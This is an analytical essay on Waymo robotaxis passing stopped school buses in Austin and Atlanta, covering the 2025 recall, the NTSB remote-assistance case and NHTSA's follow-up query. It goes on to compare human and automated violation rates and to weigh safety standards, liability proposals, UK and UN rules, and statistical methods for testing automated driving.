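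The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) had cameras on all 519 of its buses. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter dated 20 November, the district's lawyers counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one case, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, a district spokesman told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

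Waymo filed a recall on 10 December, which put the defect and the fix on the public record. Waymo owned all the cars and had finished updating their software on 17 November, so none had to be taken to a garage.

### Two norms in the wrong order

Waymo's cars are designed not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses, according to the company's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). This norm is sensible, since a car should move if it is blocking a bus that is trying to pull out. But if a car was already stopping or waiting for a school bus and the software determined that it might be impeding that bus or another priority vehicle, the car set off again while the school bus's signals were still on.

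So the cars had two norms, to wait for a school bus with its signals on and to keep out of a priority vehicle's way, and the second could override the first. In a system of ranked rules, this would mean the rules were in the wrong order. Most people would also see that the norms seldom conflict here, because a bus letting children off doesn't need other cars to move.

The rule about priority vehicles already existed, but Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Suppose a car moves off whenever it estimates a more than 50% chance that it is blocking a bus. If the old prediction method gave 10% beside a stopped school bus, the wrong order would have no effect, but if the new method gave 60%, the same rule would make the car drive past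 the stop arm.

The new method could still have been more accurate overall. Tests of its predictions alone might have missed the problem, because a mistaken estimate of a bus driver's intentions does no harm until another part of the software acts on it. Engineers would have had to test the whole system in scenes with an active school bus and keep each car waiting long enough for the second rule to take effect.

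After Waymo's fix, getting out of the way no longer took priority over staying still for a school bus. This is more robust than correcting the prediction, because the car should now wait whatever it predicts. The fix still depends on the car recognising that the bus's signals are on.

The filing does not identify which components learned from data and which ones engineers wrote. At Waymo, Baniodeh and colleagues trained networks on recordings to predict road users' movements, but that does not show what the recalled software contained. The case is therefore poor evidence for or against learned driving, but better evidence that priorities are hard to get right. Waymo describes a similar problem in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), saying its cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones because they wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise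 the zone, or both.

The wrong order also doesn't explain every pass. Atlanta's schools had reported six passes since May 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), so the earliest apparently happened months before the August release. The two districts had together counted 25 passes by late November, while Waymo attributed 12 citations to the defect. Some passes may not have led to citations, but the cars probably had other problems too.

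### Passes after the fix

Austin ISD complained that five of the 19 violations it had reported came after 5 November, the day Waymo wrote to say it had updated its software. Those five are weak evidence that the fix failed, because Waymo was still installing it car by car until 17 November and all five happened by the 14th. The later violations are stronger evidence because they happened after the rollout ended. On 1 December, a Waymo car passed an Austin bus that had been stationary with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to the district's account in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. More violations followed on 11, 13 and 19 December.

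In early December, the district had offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot for tests. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that Waymo brought two cars and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers for four hours (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). In a statement to The Independent, Waymo called the session a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions" (*Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*).

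The interest in light patterns suggests that Waymo also wanted its cars to get better at recognising when a school bus's lights are flashing. A car that mistakes flashing lights for unlit ones will drive on even if it ranks its rules correctly. Recordings of seven buses in a parking lot could add useful variety, but they would lack much of what makes the task difficult on a road, such as low sun, lorries in the way and lights that come into view late. Hafezizadeh said that Waymo's cars committed two or three more violations after the session, but this does not show that it was useless, because new data can take weeks to affect a fleet's software.

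### The remote assistant who answered "No"

The best-documented case happened at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. A school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin and was picking up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The road is undivided, with two through lanes each way. An empty Waymo car was approaching from the opposite direction.

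1. The Waymo car stopped, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three passenger vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus, this time in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
5. A remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same.

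Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and people were presumably driving the other five. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB does not explain the worker's answer or say what the video feed showed. The question may not have helped, because it combined two questions. Someone could answer "No" after failing to recognise a school bus or to notice its lights.

Companies usually present remote assistance as a safeguard for situations that the software finds difficult. In this case, the car was already doing the right thing, and the human answer led it to do the wrong one. An answer from a person is evidence, and software can weigh it against what the sensors have detected. Suppose the car had estimated a 90% chance that the signals were on, and that remote workers answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the signals are on after a "No" are

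$$\frac{0.90}{0.10} \times \frac{0.02}{0.98} \approx 0.18$$

which is a probability of about 16%. If passing an active school bus is 50 times as bad as waiting for no reason, the car should wait whenever the probability is above about 2%, so it should stay where it is and perhaps ask a second person. With workers who are right only 90% of the time, the probability after a "No" would be 50%.

These numbers are invented, and the NTSB does not report how confident the car was. A car that gave human answers too little weight would also cause trouble, since it might sit for an hour behind an empty bus with a faulty light. But wrongly passing a school bus is much worse than waiting too long behind one, so a remote worker's "Yes, wait" could reasonably carry more weight than a "No, go".

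The other drivers were no better as a model, since a policy that imitated the five of them would have passed the bus without stopping. Their behaviour was also misleading evidence of whether the bus's signals were on. When four vehicles drive freely past a bus, its signals are usually off, so a policy trained on recordings, or a remote worker, might learn to rely on that cue. The cue fails on roads where drivers often ignore school buses. The Waymo car may also have influenced the driver behind it, who went only after it had moved.

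### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the defect. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as writing that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A query can lead to a new or wider recall, but opening one does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed.

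NHTSA's "majority" is hard to interpret because the agency treats the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished the update, and roughly 36 school weeks passed between then and the query. If NHTSA's count covers only those two periods, a constant weekly rate would put about 80% of the incidents after the update, while a bare majority would mean the rate had fallen by about three quarters. Either way, a complete fix would have left almost no incidents after the update.

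Waymo's statement about citations is more encouraging. Austin recorded about one violation per school week in December and early January. At that rate, Austin alone would have had about 20 violations in the roughly 20 school weeks between the start of April and the query. If there were really none, the cars must have improved a great deal. However, the claim is Waymo's own, and it covers citations, which are issued only if a camera or an officer catches the car and the police act. Many buses outside Austin have no cameras.

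The recall covered 3,067 vehicles and the query covers 2,895, but neither figure is the number of cars that passed a bus. The recall figure includes every driverless-capable Waymo with fifth-generation software released between 20 August and 5 November 2025, all of which had the defect. NHTSA has not publicly explained the smaller figure. The most likely reason is that Waymo had retired some of these cars in the meantime.

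### Are people any better?

Human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally. In the 2026 survey by the National Association of State Directors of Pupil Transportation Services, 101,334 bus drivers reported 56,024 illegal passes on a single day, or about 0.55 per bus (School Bus Fleet (2026)). That rate implies about 38 million illegal passes a school year across all US school buses. The rate is higher in Texas, where bus drivers reported an average of 1.3 passes each on one day in April 2024, according to TexEdNews' *Stopped Texas School Buses Were Illegally Passed an Average of 1.3 Times*.

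Waymo has claimed more than once that its cars do better than human drivers. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that the November update brought them to "a level better than human drivers" (KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025)). The company often adds that its cars have twelve times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. Even if correct, that figure covers crashes in all kinds of driving. None of the school bus violations led to a crash, so the figure does not measure how often the cars obey this law. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses illegally before it decided on the recall, but the recall report does not include those rates.

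A fair comparison needs the same rate for both:

$$\text{violation rate} = \frac{\text{illegal passes}}{\text{times a driver had to stop for a school bus}}$$

The national survey counts illegal passes but not the vehicles that had to stop. If 100 vehicles a day have to stop for a typical bus, 0.55 passes a day is a violation rate of 0.55%. If 500 do, the rate is 0.11%. Peña has said that Waymo's cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". If that means 2,000, and the cars illegally passed three buses a week across the country, their rate was 0.15%, between the two human rates.

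In Austin, the same cameras, police and law apply to everyone, so Waymo's violations can be compared with other drivers'. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports that the district had issued more than 7,000 violations, of which Waymo's 24 were about 0.3%. Whether that is high depends on Waymo's share of the vehicles that had to stop. If its share was 0.1%, its cars were more than three times as likely as other vehicles to pass illegally, but if it was 1%, they were about a third as likely.

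Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, said that about 98% of people who received one violation in the first semester did not receive a second, while Waymo kept receiving them. The comparison is harsh, since a fleet meets far more school buses than one driver does, and some people without a second violation may not have met another bus. But a company that controls every car's software can correct them all at once, so repeated violations after an update are more worrying than the same number by 24 different people.

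In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had encountered a stopped school bus (*Information Request ID PE25013-1*, 2025). The answer would supply the missing count of encounters for Waymo, if "encountered" means that the bus had its signals on and the law required the car to stop. For human drivers, someone would have to watch footage from a sample of the same stops and count both the vehicles that waited and those that passed. The count should exclude cars stuck behind another stopped car, because their drivers could not have passed the bus. The comparison would also have to match the type of road and the time of day, and record whether children were in the road. According to The Independent, children were visible in seven of the first 22 Austin videos.

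## How careful must an automated driver be, and how can that be tested?

A fleet that passed stopped school buses as often as the average human driver does would still be breaking the law. Whether matching the average is good enough depends on which human driver is used as the standard.

### Which human driver?

The lowest standard with serious support is the average driver. In 2017 the German ethics commission said that automated systems should be licensed only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) reports that the German car industry has since adopted this "positive risk balance" as its guide. It also cites a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves, which popularised the idea that cars only 10% safer than people should go on the road. The argument is that a fleet saves lives if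 it kills fewer people per mile than the drivers it replaces. But the average includes people who are drunk or texting. Drunk-driving crashes account for roughly 30% of US road deaths, so a car that drove only as well as a sober person could comfortably beat the average.

Waymo also uses a stricter comparison, the always-attentive driver of its NIEON model, though this tests only reactions and not the speed of approach.

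British law already expects human drivers to be careful and competent, and the UK government and the United Nations have both chosen this standard for automated cars. The standard covers anticipating hazards as well as reacting to them. Koopman supports it too. He and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, argue that a car should also be free of negligence in each crash.

*Ten Times Safer*, an essay in the automated driving newsletter Changing Lanes, proposes a stricter standard than any of these. It says that automated cars should be ten times safer than people overall and no worse than people in any single set of operating conditions. It criticises the careful and competent standard by pointing to the more than 40,000 deaths that human driving caused in 2023. That criticism is unfair, because the death toll comes from all drivers, including the careless ones whom the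 standard excludes. The requirement for each set of conditions is more useful, since a good overall record can hide bad driving in particular conditions.

### A duty of care for computers

Widen and Koopman propose in *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023) that legislatures create a legal category called the "computer driver". If an automated car drove in a way that would be negligent for a person, anyone it injured could sue the manufacturer for negligence. The manufacturer could use the usual defences, such as arguing that the injured person was partly to blame. In Koopman and Widen's *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, the test is whether the computer showed at least the care expected of an attentive and unimpaired human in similar circumstances.

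Suppose a driverless car runs a red light and hits someone on a crosswalk. In a product liability case, the injured person may have to show that the software was defective, which can require expensive experts. Under the proposal, a jury would apply the same standard it applies to a human driver, and running the red light would usually be enough to show fault. The proposal would also preserve the American system in which the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate driving.

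The moral argument is that a good average does not excuse a particular act. A surgeon with an excellent record is still liable for operating while drunk, and Koopman and Widen write that a person who saves 1,000 lives does not get "a coupon for one free homicide". They add that an average may not show who gets hurt. In one of their hypotheticals, total deaths fall by half, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. A duty of care also applies from the first crash, when nobody has enough data for a reliable average.

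They want automated cars to do better than people in crashes overall, as well as in the crashes the cars cause. Measuring only blame would miss the problem with a fleet that braked unpredictably, which might be hit from behind twice as often as human drivers without ever being legally at fault.

Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026) gives the best reply. It is sympathetic to holding robotaxis to the standard of professional drivers but raises several problems. After any crash, someone can argue that more caution would have prevented it, so a company might never be cleared. The company's explanations could become unofficial rules, and companies might respond by avoiding complicated streets. Meanwhile, drunk or exhausted people would drive the miles that a safer machine could have driven.

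The number of deaths caused by a delay depends on how much driving it affects. Suppose a fleet has a death rate 20% below an average of 1.2 per 100 million miles. If it drives a billion miles a year, it prevents about 2.4 deaths annually. If it drove all of the roughly 3.2 trillion miles that Americans drive each year, it would prevent about 7,700. Holding back today's fleets for a year would therefore directly cause few deaths, but a rule that permanently slowed their growth could cause many. These estimates assume that each robotaxi mile replaces a mile with an average human driver, but some rides replace a bus journey or a walk, and robotaxis also drive empty between rides.

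As Changing Lanes acknowledges, the argument from delay goes too far, because it would justify any car that beat the average, however it behaved around children. Negligence claims also don't ban anything, since a manufacturer whose cars seldom drive negligently would occasionally pay compensation and carry on, much as insured drivers do. The problem of hindsight is more serious. To address it, Changing Lanes sensibly proposes that regulators write down in advance where extra caution is required, starting with obvious places such as school zones, and state that a bad outcome elsewhere does not automatically mean the car was at fault.

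### The United Kingdom

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads in Great Britain should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The government published a draft in June 2026 (UK government, *Automated vehicles*, 2026). The consultation closed on 9 September, and the final version should go before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026).

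The draft describes careful driving in ten principles of behaviour. For example, cars should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather, behave predictably, and be considerate around children and disabled people. Cars should also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any one group of road users.

The government considered a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but decided against it because British trials are too small to produce enough data, police records are unreliable in some areas, and crash statistics are available only after the car is on the road. The government also declined to set a standard higher than "careful and competent", partly because nobody had defined one.

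Assessors therefore have to judge behaviour. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has worked with vehicle approval officials to adapt its examiners' assessment framework for automated cars. RDW, the Dutch authority that approved Tesla's FSD, is considering a similar method for automated lane-keeping systems. It defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

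The UK government assumes that if cars behave carefully and competently, they will collectively be as safe as careful and competent people. This assumption could be wrong, because a car might slow down correctly outside every school an examiner visits and still fail to detect one child in a thousand.

Under one principle, any human comparisons or data that a company uses to show that its car is safe should be representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow traffic rules. Recordings of ordinary traffic would need filtering to meet this condition. The principle applies to evidence of safety, but does not expressly restrict the recordings that a company uses for training.

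### The UN regulation

The United Nations has drafted Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems, and its vehicle-rules forum voted for it on 24 June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the vote as adoption, but the regulation is officially still a draft. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July, it will take effect unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, by the end of January 2027.

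The regulation requires a car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but it does not convert this into a score. As the session reports published with UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explain, it relies less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on three other things:

- a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for finding and controlling risks, which auditors check
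- a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the car is safe enough
- monitoring and reporting once the car is in service

This approach suits a technology that no fixed list of tests could cover, but it leaves a lot to judgement. Two manufacturers could propose different speeds for passing a school queue, each with a reasonable argument, and the approval authority would have to decide whether both were careful. Officials were still revising the guidance on interpreting the requirements in 2026, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

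*First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Bennett Jones, adds that systems cannot rely on software that modifies itself by learning in real time. A company could presumably still train a policy on recordings, as long as the policy did not keep changing on the road.

### The United States and California

The UN has also produced a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Bennett Jones notes that Canada would have to pass its own regulation before the text had legal force there. The United States helped draft the text, and in January 2026 the US representative said the country would publish the draft for public comment.

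The US does not currently require federal approval before a car goes on sale. As Koopman and Widen explain, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. These standards cover equipment and crash protection, not how carefully a computer drives. NHTSA can require crash reports, investigate defects and seek recalls. When it asked whether the Waymo car in Santa Monica had "exercised appropriate caution", it applied a standard of care to one crash without having published a general definition of that standard.

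California officials have more direct control because companies must hold state permits, and in November 2026 they used it to bar Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Under a state law that took effect in July 2026, police can also send a manufacturer a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. This solves the problem officers in San Bruno had when they found no driver to ticket. However, a notice records a violation, so a manufacturer may never receive one for a car that passes a school below the speed limit but too fast for the conditions.

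### What the deployed fleets show

The most favourable figures come from Waymo. In a peer-reviewed 2025 paper, Kusano and other Waymo researchers compared the company's crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. The UK government quotes the results, without confidence intervals, as 85% fewer serious-injury crashes, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. It also cites research on insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 92% fewer bodily injury claims but relied on data supplied by Waymo.

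*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a more independent analysis from IIHS, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, driven between 2021 and 2024, with 222 billion miles of human driving in the same urban areas. It left out motorways, where Waymo did not yet operate without a driver. The preprint has not yet been peer reviewed, and the mileage data still come from Waymo.

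Their main difficulty was that robotaxi companies had to report even trivial contact, while people often don't report minor crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They excluded 78% of the 736 incidents they assessed across all companies. The table compares the remaining Waymo crashes with the number expected at the human rate. A rate ratio of 0.5 would mean half as many crashes per mile.

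| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 203 | 0.32 (0.25 to 0.40) |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 74 | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32) |
| Hit from behind, two vehicles | 13 | 22 | 0.60 (0.35 to 1.03) |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 4.2 | 0.24 (0.03 to 1.69) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 (0.38 to 3.69) |

The overall result is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crashed less often than the average driver. The evidence for vulnerable road users is much weaker. The pedestrian interval runs from 97% fewer crashes to 69% more, and if the researchers had counted three more pedestrian incidents, the ratio would have been about 0.95. The cyclist ratio is slightly above 1, but it is based on only three crashes, so the true crash rate could be much lower or much higher than that of human drivers.

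The cyclist result looks very different from the 82% reduction in Waymo's paper, although both studies cover mostly the same miles. Waymo's figure is for crashes with a reported injury, and its researchers also adjust for crashes that people never report. Teoh and colleagues count any contact with a cyclist that seemed serious enough to report, whether or not it caused an injury. With so few events, these differences in method can change the conclusion.

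The comparison may be biased in either direction. Waymo's cars drove mainly on dense city streets, where drivers meet more cyclists than in the wider urban areas that supplied the human figures. A better-matched human rate might therefore be higher, which would make Waymo look better. But 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, so fewer people could be injured. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They also stress that doing better than the average driver does not prove that a car is safe.

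The findings apply only to Waymo. Other companies publish little or no mileage data, so nobody can calculate a rate for them. The researchers want a national requirement to report mileage by month and place, and whether anyone was supervising the car.

### How many miles would be enough?

Deaths are too rare for the current fleets to prove much about them. If a fleet has a true rate of λ deaths per mile, and deaths happen independently, the chance of none in *n* miles is

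$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5% and solve for λ:

$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Recent US road death rates have been around 1.2 per 100 million miles. A fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.000000012) to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. Waymo's total of more than 200 million miles would not be enough even if nobody had died.

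A safe fleet could easily fail this test. If its true death rate were half the average, the expected number of deaths in 250 million miles would be 1.5, and the chance of having none would be only 22%. After one death, the fleet would need about 395 million miles in total to show that its rate was below average, and after two, about 525 million. Passing the test also doesn't show that the car is as safe as a careful driver. A careful driver's death rate would be below average, so it would take more miles to show that the car matched it.

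The calculation also assumes the fleet stays the same, but companies keep changing their software and moving into new cities. Koopman and Widen point out that a faulty update can cause a cluster of crashes across a fleet, so a long clean record under one version is limited evidence about the next. Waymo's school bus violations increased after such an update.

The next table applies the same formula to rarer and more common events. The human rates for pedestrian crashes come from Teoh and colleagues, and the UK death rate from Koopman and Widen. The figures for children are illustrative and assume that one in ten pedestrian crashes involves a child, and that US drivers kill 200 child pedestrians a year while driving 3.2 trillion miles.

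| Event | Human rate | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Reported pedestrian crash | 1 per 12 million miles | 36 million |
| Any road death, US | 1 per 83 million | 250 million |
| Reported crash with a child pedestrian | 1 per 119 million | 360 million |
| Any road death, UK | 1 per 192 million | 580 million |
| Death of a child pedestrian | 1 per 16 billion | 48 billion |

The last figure is about 240 times Waymo's total mileage. Even crashes that cause a child only minor injuries are so rare per mile that a fleet could drive past schools too fast for years before the problem showed up in its statistics. Most of a fleet's miles also provide little evidence of how safely it drives around children, yet a mile on an empty street at 3 a.m. counts the same as one outside a school at 8:25.

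This makes any standard that protects particular groups hard to check. The British principle against disproportionate risk and the proposal that automated cars should be no worse than human drivers in any setting are both reasonable, but each group or setting has fewer crashes than the whole, so regulators would need more miles to check each one. For children, regulators could not collect enough crash data in time to decide whether to allow a car on the road.

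### Tests that don't wait for a crash

Scenario tests avoid the wait by creating the rare event on purpose. If testers know how often each dangerous situation arises and how often the car fails in it, they can estimate the crash rate as

$$\lambda = \sum_i f_i\, p_i$$

where *f*ᵢ is how often situation *i* occurs per mile and *p*ᵢ is the chance that the car crashes in it. Suppose a child steps out from behind a vehicle directly ahead of the car once every 10 million miles, and the car hits the child in 2% of simulated runs. This situation would then cause one collision every 500 million miles. By the same rule of three, 150 runs without a hit would be enough to show that the failure rate was below 2%, if the runs were a fair sample of what happens on the road.

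Simulation makes *p* easy to estimate, but it cannot measure *f*. If children step out ten times as often as assumed on the fleet's routes, the estimate becomes one collision every 50 million miles, although the car's test score stays the same. The sum also omits any situation that nobody thought to include. The value of *p* may also be wrong if simulated children behave more predictably than real ones, or if the simulator gives the car a clearer view than its sensors would. The UN regulation partly addresses this by requiring an evaluation of the test methods themselves, according to the UK government. Track tests with dummies help check the simulator, but they allow far fewer runs.

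Scenario tests also tend to begin when the danger appears, so Koopman's objection to NIEON applies to them. To test caution, assessors need to watch the car when no danger appears. In an audit of conduct, people would examine how the car drove past schools, parked vehicles and crosswalks, and compare that with what a careful driver would do.

Audits provide much more data than crashes because every pass is an observation. If auditors checked 3,000 randomly chosen passes of a school queue and found none above the agreed speed, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the car went too fast in fewer than one pass in 1,000. A fleet of a few thousand cars could supply that many passes quickly.

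The auditors should choose passes from the fleet's ordinary driving, after the event, so that the company cannot prepare the car for an inspection. They should judge each approach without knowing whether a child later stepped out. This would largely remove the hindsight problem that Changing Lanes raises, because an approach that ended in a crash would look the same up to that moment as one where no child appeared. They would need the raw video as well as the software's list of objects, because the list would omit any child the software missed.

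An audit would still not show how often a car's brakes or detectors fail in an emergency, so scenario tests are needed too. The audit also depends on an agreed idea of careful driving. In *Being good (at driving)*, Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have debated how to define good driving for over a century, and propose a framework, "drivership", to unite the competing ideas for both people and machines. RDW's definition suggests a more direct method for a single school street. A regulator could record the speeds of drivers who would qualify for examiner training as they passed the queue at drop-off time, and set the car's limit at a speed that nine in ten of them stayed below.
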